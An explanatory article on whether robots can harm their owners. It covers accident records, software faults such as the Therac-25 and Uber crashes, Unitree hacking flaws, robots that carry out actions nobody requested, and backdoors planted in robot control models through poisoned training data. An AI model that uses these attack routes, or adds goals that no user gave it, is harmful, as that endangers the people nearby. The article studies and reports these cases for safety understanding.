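Most of the Ohio injuries were minor. In 85% of claims the worker needed only medical care or missed no more than a week of work, and one claim was for a death. The yearly number of claims fell by 51% over the two decades, which Suresh and colleagues think may partly reflect better safety standards. A "robot-related" injury was not always something a robot did. In 202 of the claims the robot had no power, and about a fifth of all claims were for overexertion, such as a back strain from handling parts.

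These counts are rough. Layne believes that 41 is probably too low, because some descriptions are too brief to identify a robot. NIOSH researchers had earlier counted 61 deaths for 1992 to 2015, which ISHN's *OSHA in the age of robotics* repeats. Some of the gap may exist because Layne excluded cases in which "robot" described only the victim's usual job. The Hustle reported the 61 deaths as a total for injuries and deaths combined. According to NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, investigators in Washington State still find robot injuries by searching for keywords, and a standard classification would help.

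Neither Layne nor Suresh and colleagues sorted the cases by whether the robot had malfunctioned, which is a larger gap for an owner. Their figures show that most injuries happened close to fixed industrial machines, often while people were repairing them, but not how many resulted from a fault.

### Robots that supposedly went rogue

The Hustle describes a 2015 death in which a robot "goes rogue". Wanda Holbrook, a 57-year-old technician, was repairing machinery at a car-parts factory in Ionia, Michigan, when a robot's arm entered the section she was working in and crushed her head. Her husband sued five engineering firms, alleging that the arm had gone there against its programming. His claim is not an investigator's finding, but even if it is accurate, a fault in the software or the safety barriers would explain what happened.

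Failed sensors reportedly caused the death of Ana Maria Vital at a Californian food plant in 2009. She had entered the cage of a box-stacking robot to remove a jammed box, and the robot, carrying out its ordinary task, gripped her as if she were a box and crushed her torso.

A Tesla case that often appears in lists of humanoid attacks was another factory accident, in which a person was working beside a machine that still had power. Infobae, an Argentine news site, reports that a robot built to move aluminium parts pinned a software engineer at the company's Austin factory and dug its metal claws into his back and arm, according to witnesses. Somebody had forgotten to switch off one of three robots on the line. Another worker pressed the emergency stop, and the official injury report recorded a cut to the engineer's left hand. Infobae dates the accident to 2023, while other reports place it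 in 2021 and say it became public in 2023.

### The humanoid incidents of 2026

Humanoid robots move among the public without a cage, so some of their accidents are filmed. In one video, from an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia, a customer shook an assistant's hand, then tried to shake a robot's. Infobae reports that the robot did not raise its hand and the man shoved its shoulder. Seconds later it moved towards him, kicking and swinging its arms, until two employees held it back. Kiến Thức, a Vietnamese news site, noted that there were no reports of injuries, and that the robot's model, its operator and any official explanation from the manufacturer were unknown.

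Kiến Thức suggested that the robot may have been trying to keep its balance. A humanoid that is pushed will step, lean and swing its arms to get its centre of gravity back over its feet, and a noisy sensor or a miscalculated direction could send it towards a person. This explains the timing and some of the flailing, but it is a less convincing explanation for repeated kicks at the man who pushed it. Ameesha S (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Attacks Man After Being Pushed At Russian Electronics Store*, points out that the video does not establish that the robot acted on its own, and that somebody may have been steering it remotely. One commenter dismissed the scene as pure show. No account published so far has ruled out remote control or staging.

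If the balance explanation is right, the classification depends on what went wrong. A bad sensor reading would make it a fault. If every part worked and the robot struck the man because it had learned to stay upright by striking out, the case would come close to unprompted harm, though it would not be retaliation. Kiến Thức notes that switching the motors off whenever somebody touches the robot would not be a simple remedy, because a humanoid without power can fall on people.

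The phrase "as intended" comes from coverage of an earlier kick. In *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, Prada (2026) reported in June that a Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid weighing about 70 pounds, had spin-kicked a boy at an event in China's Xinjiang region. The boy doubled over and fell but was not seriously hurt. The article's subheading attributes the claim that the robot was functioning as intended to unnamed "engineers", and the body of the article doesn't mention the claim again.

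That claim could well be true of the robot's movement but not of the result. Somebody may have programmed or triggered a spin kick for the show, and the robot may have performed it correctly while a child was standing too close. The incident would then resemble the 1984 death, and the blame would fall on whoever let children stand within range. Prada does not discuss whether anyone was controlling the robot remotely, so an operator's command remains possible, as does a fault.

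Infobae describes another incident in China, in which a G1 performing a choreographed routine turned unexpectedly towards the front row. Its outstretched arm hit one child in the face and grazed another. Infobae gives no date or province. It blames such episodes on technical failures or programming errors and denies that the robots decide to attack, but it cites no investigation of this incident. The choreography suggests that the robot was following stored movements rather than a plan of its own. The routine may have had a fault, the robot may have lost track of its position on the floor, or the turn may have been a correct step performed too near the audience. The report also doesn't rule out remote control.

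*Un robot devient fou et se déchaîne (encore) sur un humain* (Filankembo, 2026) reported in September that a Unitree humanoid had suddenly kicked and punched its engineer in a robotics laboratory in Zhejiang province. The word "fou" (mad) in the title describes how the attack looked but does not identify the cause. The cause could be a software fault, since engineers test unfinished software in laboratories, but a command with an unforeseen effect would look the same. Infobae describes another laboratory video in which two technicians entered a command and, seconds later, a robot hanging from a hook thrashed its arms towards them. The Zhejiang robot may also have been remotely controlled, or the attack staged.

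### How much the record can settle

None of these deaths or incidents is a confirmed case of a robot harming its owner unprompted. The best-documented accidents appear to have been caused by people working near powered machines, inadequate barriers and, in some cases, malfunctions. There is too little evidence to confirm a cause for the 2026 humanoid incidents, and video does not show what signals a robot was receiving.

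The factory record is also a poor test of whether unprompted harm can happen. A robot that repeats 27 steps doesn't choose how to reach a goal, so it can't choose a harmful way. Decades of accidents with such machines are therefore weak evidence about robots that interpret spoken requests and make their own plans. Few of these have been in homes, because makers have only just begun to sell them.

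Even if 10,000 household robots worked for a year without a single unprompted injury, the true rate could still be as high as one injury a year for every 3,300 robots, at the usual 95% level of confidence. If each robot had a yearly chance p of causing such an injury, the probability of seeing none would be (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000. The calculation assumes that somebody would recognise each injury as unprompted, which the Saratov video suggests could be hard.

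The record also gives little support to people who expect harm to come only from orders, faults or viruses. None of the cases above is a confirmed attack by a hacker or a virus, but few people would conclude from this that robots can't be hijacked.

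## How does a software fault make a robot dangerous?

A software fault can hurt someone only if it reaches the motors, or whatever else delivers the force, and nothing stops the machine in time. Investigators have traced that path closely in a radiation machine from the 1980s and a self-driving test car, neither of which is a household robot. Nobody ordered either machine to hurt anyone, and no outsider interfered with it.

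### Programs that act in the wrong order

The Therac-25, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, treated cancer patients with radiation. Eleven were in use in the United States and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed the events from lawsuits and government files.

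The machine had two modes. For shallow tumours, it used a beam of electrons, which magnets on a rotating turntable spread to a safe concentration. For deeper ones, it produced X-rays, which required an electron current about 100 times stronger. The turntable then had to put a metal target and a thick filter in the beam's path. The great danger was running the strong current with the turntable in the wrong position. Older machines had mechanical and electrical interlocks to prevent this, but in this one AECL relied mainly on software checks.

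On 21 March 1986 an experienced operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, and pressed the return key to move through the other entries. The machine ran several programs at once, and they shared memory. One had already loaded the X-ray settings and was spending about eight seconds adjusting a set of magnets. It cleared a marker too early, so it checked for changes only at the start of the adjustment and missed her correction. Another program read the correction and moved the turntable to the electron position. The screen showed the right prescription and the words "beam ready".

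When the operator started the treatment, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. The display showed 6 units delivered of the 202 she had requested. The machine often paused for trivial reasons, so she pressed the key to proceed. The patient had felt something like hot coffee on his back and was getting up to find help when the beam hit him again. She didn't know, because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. His prescribed dose was 180 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. Later simulations put the actual dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, and he died five months after the treatment.

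Engineers call this kind of fault a *race condition*, because the result depends on which of two programs finishes first. Race conditions are hard to find because they appear only with particular timing. Leveson and Turner report that AECL's engineers tested the Tyler machine for a day without reproducing the malfunction, and that one of them reportedly said it could not overdose a patient. Four days after the machine went back into service, the same operator made the same correction for another man, who died three weeks later. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with her until they found that the overdose depended on how fast she typed.

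AECL had made such denials before. After the first overdose, in Georgia, it told the hospital that the suspected failure was impossible. After the second, in Ontario, it blamed a switch, though it could not show that the switch had failed, and said its changes had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. Staff in Yakima, Washington, relied on that figure to rule out the machine when one of their patients developed burns. AECL's 1983 safety analysis had left out programming errors. It put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying the number.

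As a temporary fix for the Tyler fault, AECL had hospitals remove the cap from the "cursor up" key and tape over its contacts. In January 1987 the Yakima machine overdosed another patient, apparently because of a different timing error. According to the University of Washington's *Software Can Kill*, he died that April of complications related to the overdose.

The fault that killed the two men in Tyler was also present in an earlier model, the Therac-20. At the University of Chicago, it tripped fuses and breakers whenever a new class of students began practising on the machine. Nobody was hurt, because separate protective circuits prevented the beam from turning on, whatever the software did. Leveson and Turner concluded that safety is a quality of the whole system, not of the software itself. They also warned against relying on fixing individual errors, because "there will always be another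 bug".

Household robots also run many programs at once. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (2025) examined programs built with the Robot Operating System, a common toolkit for connecting a robot's parts. It identified 364 defects in how those parts interact and analysed 121 in detail. The defects affected every stage from receiving a task to carrying it out, and their causes included poor synchronisation and mismatched settings. The study did not measure how often such defects injure people. In the kitchen, one might make the robot swing its arm before the program that looks for people has finished its check.

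### Old and wrong readings

A sensor reading can be correct when the sensor takes it and wrong by the time the robot uses it. Suppose a robot's arm moves at 1 metre per second and the position data it relies on is 250 milliseconds old. The distance it covers in that time is its speed multiplied by the delay:

1 m/s × 0.25 s = 0.25 m

An arm that moves at 1 metre per second and takes a quarter of a second to react travels 25 centimetres before it responds to any change. If it can slow down at 5 metres per second squared, braking adds another 10 centimetres (v²/2a), for a total of 35. An owner reaching towards the arm at the same speed closes the gap by a further 25 centimetres during the delay alone.

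A faster controller does not solve this problem. One that runs 1,000 times a second will use the same outdated reading 250 times before a new one arrives. Delays can come from a slow vision model, a busy network or two clocks that are out of sync. A robot can avoid acting on old data if its software timestamps each reading and stops the robot when the newest one is too old.

Sensor readings can also be wrong from the start. The Therac-25 tracked its turntable with three switches, whose on and off states formed a three-digit position code. While investigating the Ontario overdose, AECL found that one broken connection could make the code ambiguous. The locking pin meant to confirm the position could also slide into place when the turntable was far out of line, so both signals could be wrong at once. AECL changed the position code so that any single switch could fail without hiding the true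 position. Leveson and Turner think that a software error, rather than a switch fault, probably caused the overdose.

### A pedestrian with no past

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49 (KPBS, 2019), as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its experimental driving system, and a human operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

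The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. The system then had to classify her and predict her path. It based its predictions partly on the typical goal of each class of object, such as a vehicle following its lane, and partly on the object's earlier positions. But whenever the classification changed, the system discarded those positions and started again.

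| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
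| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but the system could have predicted her path only from a continuous record of her positions. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and even if it had, Uber had not programmed it to expect people to cross away from a crosswalk.

At 1.5 seconds the system planned to steer around her. Three-tenths of a second later she had moved further into the lane, so the plan no longer worked. The car was then about 22 metres from her, travelling at 43 mph (19.3 metres per second). Uber had limited the system's braking to 7 metres per second squared, so the car would have needed about 27 metres to stop.

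The system did not brake hard. Uber had made it wait one second in an emergency while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, to avoid violent reactions to false alarms. It did not alert the operator when that second began. After the wait, it could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limit, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften a crash. It sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. The operator, who had been looking down towards her phone for about five seconds, turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

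The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Its classifications were what Turing called errors of conclusion, and it otherwise behaved as designed. This still counts as a software fault because the design was defective. Leveson and Turner observed in 1993 that most computer-related accidents come from omissions in software requirements, and comparatively few from coding errors. The failure to account for jaywalkers was such an omission. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators had sometimes encountered people crossing there.

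It took both a software fault and a distracted operator to cause this death. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road, and judged that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It listed Uber's poor safety practices, the state's weak oversight and Herzberg's crossing, which drugs may have affected, as contributing factors.

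Volvo's own emergency braking was also switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two radars might interfere and the brakes could not prioritize competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its system on, assuming ideal sensors. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's braking available again and changed its own software to keep an object's history when its classification changes.

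A home robot could fail in the same way with a crawling baby. If its vision model labelled the child a pet, then a cushion, then a pet again, and its software discarded the record of the child's movements each time the label changed, the robot would keep planning as if the child were not moving.

### Balance that overreacts

A humanoid stays upright by feedback. It measures how far it is leaning, corrects, and measures again. In a simplified version, each correction changes the lean by a fixed fraction g of the error, so that

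next lean = (1 − g) × current lean

If a robot corrects half of its lean in each cycle, a push that tilts it 10 degrees leaves it at 5, then 2.5, and it soon stands straight. If it corrects 2.5 times its lean, it goes from 10 degrees one way to 15 the other way, then to 22.5 back again, and its limbs swing harder with each cycle. Outdated sensor readings can have a similar effect, because the robot keeps correcting a lean that it has already corrected.

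Feedback can also fail when a robot is in a situation that its controller was not designed to handle. In 2025 a Unitree H1, a 47-kilogram humanoid, thrashed violently while hanging from a crane, launching boxes across the room before the crane fell over. VnExpress' *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* reports that its handler, Cix Liv, blamed human error because his team had started a full-body control program while the robot's feet were off the ground. Dynamic Business suggests that this confused the balance system and created a feedback loop. A robot on the floor can change its lean by pushing with a leg, but one in the air has little to push against, so the error remains and the controller keeps correcting.

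It may have been the second case in a few months, as VnExpress reports that another H1 thrashed while hanging from a crane in a Chinese factory that May. *HAFO* (2025), a paper on humanoid control, describes a controller that learned by trial and error to handle both walking and hanging from a rope, and to switch between the two without a hand-written rule. The paper presents it as the first walking controller to run stably and start safely while the robot is suspended. Until then, engineers had to know not to start a walking program with the robot in the air, and Liv's team evidently had no software safeguard against doing so.

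### Damaged files and failed updates

Software can also go wrong after its makers have finished it. A failing memory chip, a power cut during an update or an incomplete download can change the bits in a program or a setting. For example, a robot might store its arm's speed limit as eight bits, in centimetres per second. A limit of 10 is 00001010. If the leftmost bit flips, the limit becomes 10001010, which is 138, and the arm may move at up to 1.38 metres per second.

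A half-finished update can do harm even if none of its data is corrupted. If the planning layer receives a new numbered list of skills while the layer below it keeps the old one, the robot might punch when the planner calls for skill 14, a wave. Most corrupted software probably has less dramatic effects, because a program with random errors tends to crash, though a humanoid may fall over when its software crashes.

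The usual defence is a *checksum*, a number that a computer calculates from the contents of a file. The computer repeats the calculation when it loads the file, and a different result shows that the file is damaged. Leveson and Turner report that a physicist who used the Therac-25 complained that it had no checksum to detect failures in loading its tape. AECL's 1983 analysis had assumed that copying does not degrade software, and in 1986 the company still planned no tests of whether copies of its revised program were exact. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, insisted on such tests.

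A checksum shows only whether a copy matches the original. It would not have saved the patients in Tyler, because every correct copy of the program contained the fault. Deliberately damaging a file is an attack, even if the robot moves the same way as it would with a software fault.

### Movements that nobody requested

Besides faults in sensing and movement, a robot that takes spoken requests can also have faults in how it turns words into actions. Huang and colleagues tested this on four commercial robots: the humanoids Unitree G1, AgiBot X2 and Booster K1, and the four-legged Unitree Go2. Their program generated phrases that contained no direct command to move, spoke or sent them to a robot, and recorded what it did. In about 133,400 runs across 44 experimental settings, all four robots carried out actions that no user had requested. The team identified each robot's default gestures beforehand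 to avoid counting them, and repeated promising cases in fresh sessions.

A command to a robot that uses a language model has three versions: what the user meant (U), how the model interpreted it (L), and what the layer that selects movements took the model's output to be (S). In a robot that works properly, U = L = S.

Sometimes the language model is right and the layer below it is wrong, so that U = L but S differs. A user asked a G1 to write a short program that included the name of a punch, and explained that it would only print some text. The language model interpreted the request correctly and wrote the code. But the layer below scanned the model's output for the names of stored actions and could not tell an action named in code from a command to perform it, so the robot threw a real straight punch.

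In other cases the language model misinterprets the user, and the lower layer carries out the mistaken command. A user told a G1 that one of its explanations was no use. The model interpreted this as a request to move one metre to the left, and the robot received a command to walk.

In the most common failure, the model interprets the words correctly but then adds a goal. When someone asked an X2 an abstract question about an embrace, it answered, offered a hug, and gave one without waiting for a reply. Huang and colleagues found 1,240 failures of this kind, 89% of the total, compared with 70 misreadings and 78 errors in the layer below.

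These numbers do not show how often a robot will misbehave at home, because the program was searching for failures and concentrated on the kinds of phrase that had already caused them. Nearly half the failures came from robots that the researchers had connected to Google's planning model themselves, using reconstructed instructions, so a buyer would not own quite the same machine. Commands also did not always produce movement. In one check on the G1, 855 of 1,783 commands arrived when the robot could not obey them, such as a command to walk while it was sitting.

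The failures were more than chance. On the X2, between 78% and 100% of the phrases that the team retested caused a failure again, though on the Go2 the figure was 50% at best. Settings also mattered. With the same 19 actions available, one of the K1's personalities produced no failures and another produced 140.

Some failures also bypassed safeguards. The Go2 normally requires confirmation before it leaps forward, because the leap could hurt someone nearby. But when the language model detected no request to jump, the layer below could still start the leap without confirmation.

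The unrequested hug is the hardest case to classify, because a goal that nobody gave the robot looks like initiative. By Shah and colleagues' distinction it counts as a fault, since nothing in the X2 test suggests that the system knew the hug was unwanted. It would come closer to unprompted harm if the robot detected the person pulling away and kept hugging. AI agents that work only in software also add steps that nobody requested, sometimes with serious results.

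### Why a fault can look deliberate

Many software faults make a robot jerk, stall or move randomly, as the H1 did on its crane. But a fault can also make a commercial robot perform the wrong movement smoothly, because its software includes a library of complete movements that its makers have already refined. Huang and colleagues recovered 42 actions from the G1's built-in software, including punches, kicks, dodges and a taunt, along with handshakes, hugs and a kiss. In the code-writing test, a single wrong match was enough to start the straight punch, because the skill was already built in.

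Such a movement can also seem aimed at the owner, who sees the robot turn to her and listen before it strikes. A robot that is talking to someone will often be facing that person, so a stored punch goes towards them even if the software has not selected a target.

The same possibility applies to the robot in the Saratov shop that moved towards a customer after he pushed it. ENTER.CO's *Robot humanoide es empujado por un cliente y parece responder con patadas* lists a preprogrammed routine among the possible causes and notes that Unitree offers combat routines for the G1, though nobody has confirmed that the Saratov robot was a G1. A stored routine would explain the repeated kicks better than a struggle for balance does, but it would not explain what started the routine. That could have been a software fault or an employee with a remote control.

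## Can a virus or a hacker turn a robot against its owner?

A hacker can make a robot hit something. At a cybersecurity conference in Shanghai in late 2025, a Unitree G1 walked on stage and, on one spoken command, struck a mannequin over the head. Hackers who look for flaws to get them fixed had already broken into the robot's operating system and taken control of its motors, according to *Two Ways to Break a Robot* (2026), an article on robot security by the investment firm Activant Capital. Nobody has publicly documented an injury caused by a hacked robot, so most of the evidence comes from staged demonstrations and flaws that researchers reported.

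### Breaking a robot and steering one

Infecting a robot with a virus is different from making it attack its owner, though people who worry about this usually combine the two. A virus copies itself, but copying alone doesn't make a robot move. The effect on the robot depends on what else the program does. A virus that deletes or scrambles files will most likely stop the robot or make it erratic, much as accidental corruption does. The robot might still fall on someone, but the damage wouldn't direct it at a particular person or produce a chosen movement.

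An attacker who wants to hurt a particular person needs the robot to keep working, because the attack depends on its cameras, balance and skills. Some of those skills are violent, such as the G1's stored punches and kicks. With a live view from the cameras, the attacker could turn the robot towards the person before starting a punch.

In experiments with learned models, steering a robot has been harder than making it fail. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of attacks on three vision-language-action models in simulation. One attack that only had to make the robot fail its task succeeded in an average of at least 98% of trials with each model. The paper's own attack, which had to make the robot carry out a whole sequence of movements chosen by the attacker, succeeded in 58%. The first figure is somewhat inflated because it includes trials the robot would have failed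 anyway. Even so, nearly all the earlier attacks the paper examined only disrupted the task or froze the arm.

### Stuxnet and Triton

Malicious code deliberately damaged machinery years before anyone sold household humanoids. The best-known example is Stuxnet, a worm (a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself) that a Belarusian security company discovered in 2010. The security company Symantec counted roughly 100,000 infected computers, but on almost all of them Stuxnet did no physical damage. It was designed to attack industrial controllers connected to a particular arrangement of motors, which matched the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz.

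When Stuxnet found that arrangement, it raised the motors from their normal 1,064 cycles per second to 1,410 for 15 minutes. About four weeks later it slowed them to 2 cycles per second for 50 minutes, then repeated the pattern. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Another part of the code interfered with valves. According to Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control, this part recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop during the attack, so the plant's systems detected nothing unusual. Most analysts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged responsibility.

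The centrifuges were not defective and turned at the speeds their controllers commanded, just as a hijacked robot's arm would go where its controller sent it. The robot's records might also be false.

The Triton malware, discovered in 2017 at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, targeted the separate safety computers that shut a plant down if, for example, the pressure rises too far. Attackers reached the workstation that engineers used to program these computers and tried to install their own code. Some of the safety computers detected a problem and shut the plant down, which led the owner to investigate. FireEye, the security company that analysed the attack, thought the attackers had caused the shutdown by accident while working towards the ability to do physical damage. The attack injured nobody, and US prosecutors later charged an employee of a Russian government research institute.

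An attack could make a robot dangerous without breaking it or steering it. Suppose an intruder switched off the software that stops a kitchen robot's arm when a person comes too close. The robot would go on clearing the worktop as before, but its arm would no longer stop when the owner reached across for her pan. If it hit her, the intruder would have contributed to the injury without choosing when it happened or how the arm moved.

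### From a way in to the motors

Owners often set up a household robot over Bluetooth, a short-range radio link, and then connect it to their home Wi-Fi. The robot exchanges data with a phone app and its maker's servers, and it downloads updates. Malicious software can enter through a flaw in any of these, or through someone with physical access to the robot.

An intruder who reaches only the chat feature may be able to change what the robot talks about but not how it moves. To change anything they like, intruders need *root access*, the highest level of permission on a computer, and they often have to exploit another flaw to get it. With root access they can replace files, read the cameras, send commands to the motors and block the updates that would shut them out.

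The intruder can then use the robot to attack other robots that have the same flaw and are within reach. A worm does this automatically. If the flaw is in the maker's servers, the intruder may not need to spread anything, because one server controls every robot connected to it.

Malicious software can also do nothing noticeable for months. An intruder might only want to watch through the cameras, or the software might wait for a particular moment or place, as Stuxnet did. An owner therefore cannot conclude from her robot's good behavior that it is free of malicious software.

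### The flaws in Unitree's robots

Most of the published research on hacking humanoids concerns Unitree, whose robots are cheap enough for researchers to buy. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes a flaw that the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed that September. The flaw was in the Bluetooth connection used to set up Wi-Fi, and it gave an attacker within Bluetooth range root access to two four-legged models and two humanoids, the G1 and the H1. IEEE Spectrum knew of no earlier major public exploit of a commercial humanoid.

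Makris and Finisterre warned that an infected robot could search for other Unitree robots nearby and infect them without anyone's help. Their published demonstration only restarted the robot. Activant Capital reports that in Shanghai, the exploit that let the team control the G1 also spread to nearby robots. If so, the team went further than the published demonstration.

The two researchers had contacted Unitree in May, and the company stopped replying in July. Nine days after the disclosure, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* noted that actual spread would depend on how owners had configured and updated their robots, which nobody measured.

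Makris had already found something more suspicious in an older model. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (April 2025) reported that Unitree had installed an apparent backdoor on its Go1 robot dogs, a hidden way in that let anyone spy on customers around the world. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that he could not tell whether the company created such openings deliberately or carelessly, and that both were equally bad. The answer determines whether the danger to the owner comes from an outsider or from the company that sold her the robot.

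A flaw in the cloud service behind a robot can let hackers attack it from any distance. Three other researchers, Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao, described such a flaw in a talk listed by the Chaos Computer Club (CCC), a German association of hackers. They reported that it let them take over any G1 connected to the internet.

The newest flaws became public in August 2026. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the security researcher Olivier Laflamme spent about three months on the G1 and found two routes to root access, one requiring a network connection to the robot and the other requiring only that the attacker be within Bluetooth range. Laflamme wrote that an intruder could spy through the robot, tamper with its perception and movement, or disable its collision detection. He also showed that a compromised G1 could attack another, but he tested this on just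 two robots in the same room.

Unitree responded much better this time. Within about two months of the report, by early August, it had fixed the part of the Bluetooth route that ran through its own servers and paid Laflamme $5,000. He called the cooperation close to ideal. The remaining defects are in the robot's own software, which takes longer to fix. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reported on 28 August that nobody had confirmed that any version of that software fixed either flaw.

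Two robots are too few to show whether a worm would take off. That depends on how many others each infected robot infects on average, a number that can be called R. Starting from one robot, the total number infected is

1 + R + R² + R³ + …

If R is one half, the total number of infected robots approaches 2 and the outbreak dies out. If R is 3, the total reaches 364 after five rounds. A G1 in a detached house may never come within Bluetooth range of another, while one in a crowded warehouse or laboratory could infect many. Laflamme's test showed that one G1 can infect another, but it did not measure R in any real place.

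### Thousands of vacuum cleaners

The largest known exposure of home robots happened without a virus. Fortune (2026) reports that Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his new $2,000 DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller and used an AI coding assistant to work out how it communicated with DJI's servers. When he connected, the servers gave him an owner's access to nearly 7,000 robots in 24 countries. He could view live camera feeds, turn on microphones and compile floor plans of strangers' homes.

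Someone exploiting the flaw could apparently move the robots too. A social media post reproduced in Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* (2026) lists movement alongside the microphone and camera, and gives the number of robots as over 10,000. The higher figure may include other products, because the flaw also affected some of DJI's power stations.

Azdoufal took his findings to the news site The Verge instead of exploiting them. DJI says in *Security and Continuous Improvement* that it found the problem itself in late January during a routine review, and that two independent researchers reported it afterwards. DJI fixed the server flaw. By late February it had also fixed a second flaw, which let people bypass a security PIN, according to DroneXL's *Sammy Hacked 7,000 ROMO Vacuums. DJI Paid Him* (2026). DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed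 thousands of homes* (2026) puts Azdoufal's reward at $30,000.

Others have abused this kind of access. In May 2024, strangers took over Ecovacs robot vacuums in at least three American homes within a week. Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets* reports that hackers made one chase a dog around a Los Angeles home while they shouted abuse through its speaker, and used another to insult its owners in El Paso, who eventually unplugged it. A third owner moved his robot to the garage. According to heise online's *Vulnerability in Evovacs vacuum robots allows remote control by hackers*, he was glad the intruders had announced themselves, because they could have watched his family in secret.

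These incidents come closest to the fear of a robot turned against its owner, because outsiders used robots to frighten people in their own homes. The reports mention no injuries, but a vacuum cleaner is light and has no arms, so this is little evidence of how safe a humanoid would be under the same kind of control.

### The American ban on new foreign robots

US officials cited several of these cases when they closed the market to new robots from abroad. Most electronic devices need authorization from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone may import or sell them in the United States. On 28 July 2026, the agency added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List, which names equipment that the government considers an unacceptable security risk and that cannot receive new authorizations. According to the FCC's notice (2026), a group of executive agencies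 convened by the White House had sent its findings the day before, and the law then required the commission to act.

The agencies gave two reasons: the United States depends too heavily on foreign supply chains, and outsiders could spy through the robots or take control of them. For the second, they cited the access to thousands of home robots in early 2026, the 2025 flaw in Unitree's robots and the apparent backdoor in its robot dogs (National Law Review, 2026). According to The Decoder's *FCC bans new Chinese robots and power inverters* (2026), they also warned of a self-spreading "humanoid botnet", a group of hijacked robots under one attacker's control.

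Besides humanoids, the ban covers nearly any robot that moves over the ground, weighs more than 4.4 pounds with its docking station, and has sensors and a network connection. That includes robot vacuums and lawn mowers but not fixed industrial arms. Ford (2026), in *US bans Chinese and foreign-made humanoid robots*, expected the ban to shut Chinese manufacturers out of the American market.

The FCC's restrictions on new foreign robots leave obvious gaps in protection against hijacking. An FCC fact sheet (2026) states that people can keep the robots they have and that shops can continue selling models that are already authorized. Researchers found the flaws in those models. Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks* reports that authorized robots may receive security updates until at least 1 January 2029.

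Makers can apply for an exemption from the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense. According to The Decoder, applicants must say where they designed and built the robot and commit to American production, but they don't have to answer any questions about security. A robot is also exempt if American components make up more than 65% of its value. The ban could therefore block a well-protected foreign robot while allowing the sale of a domestic one with a badly protected server.

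The agencies' best argument for focusing on country of origin is that some countries forbid companies from telling customers about security flaws, which could leave those flaws open for their governments to use. That is a reasonable concern about spying and sabotage by foreign states, but it doesn't apply to the strangers who hijacked the Ecovacs vacuums or to someone standing next to a robot with a Bluetooth device.

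### Corruption that no virus scan would find

A virus scanner looks for malicious programs by comparing files with known examples or watching for suspicious behaviour. It can find little in a learned model, because the model is mainly a very long list of numbers, none of which is malicious on its own. An attacker can corrupt such a model through its training data.

The attacker adds a small number of false demonstrations to the genuine ones used to train the robot. In the false ones, a chosen signal appears and the robot does something other than its chore. The model learns to reproduce both kinds, so the robot does its chores normally until the signal appears. A checksum would not reveal this backdoor, because the owner's copy of the model matches the maker's exactly.

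Li and colleagues planted backdoors of this kind in vision-language-action models by falsifying 4% of the demonstrations. They tested a version of π0 on a physical robot arm with seven joints. The arm's ordinary task was to put a cup on a plate, but when the signal was present, it was supposed to put a piece of fried chicken on the plate or in a bin. It followed the attacker's sequence in 50% of trials and completed its ordinary task in 60%.

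The 50% success rate on the real arm is slightly above the 43% to 48% that the same model averaged in simulation, so this attack worked at least as well on real hardware. The 58% average in simulation is higher because it includes two other models. A different backdoor, which only had to leave the arm stuck, fell from over 90% success in simulation to 20% on the real arm with the same model. Both attacks had harmless goals. A backdoor that works half the time on a robot that often fails anyway would be an unreliable way to hurt a particular person, though it might not take many attempts to injure someone.

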